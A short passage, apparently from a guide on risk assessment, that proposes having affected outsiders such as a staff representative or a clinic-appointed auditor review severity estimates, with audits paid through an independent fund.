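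Some estimates should come from people outside both organisations. For example, employees bear most of the harm from a leaked salary, so a staff representative could spend an hour reviewing the severity column. For a product that handles patient records, the clinic or its regulator could appoint the auditor, and the maker could pay for the audit through a fund it doesn't control.
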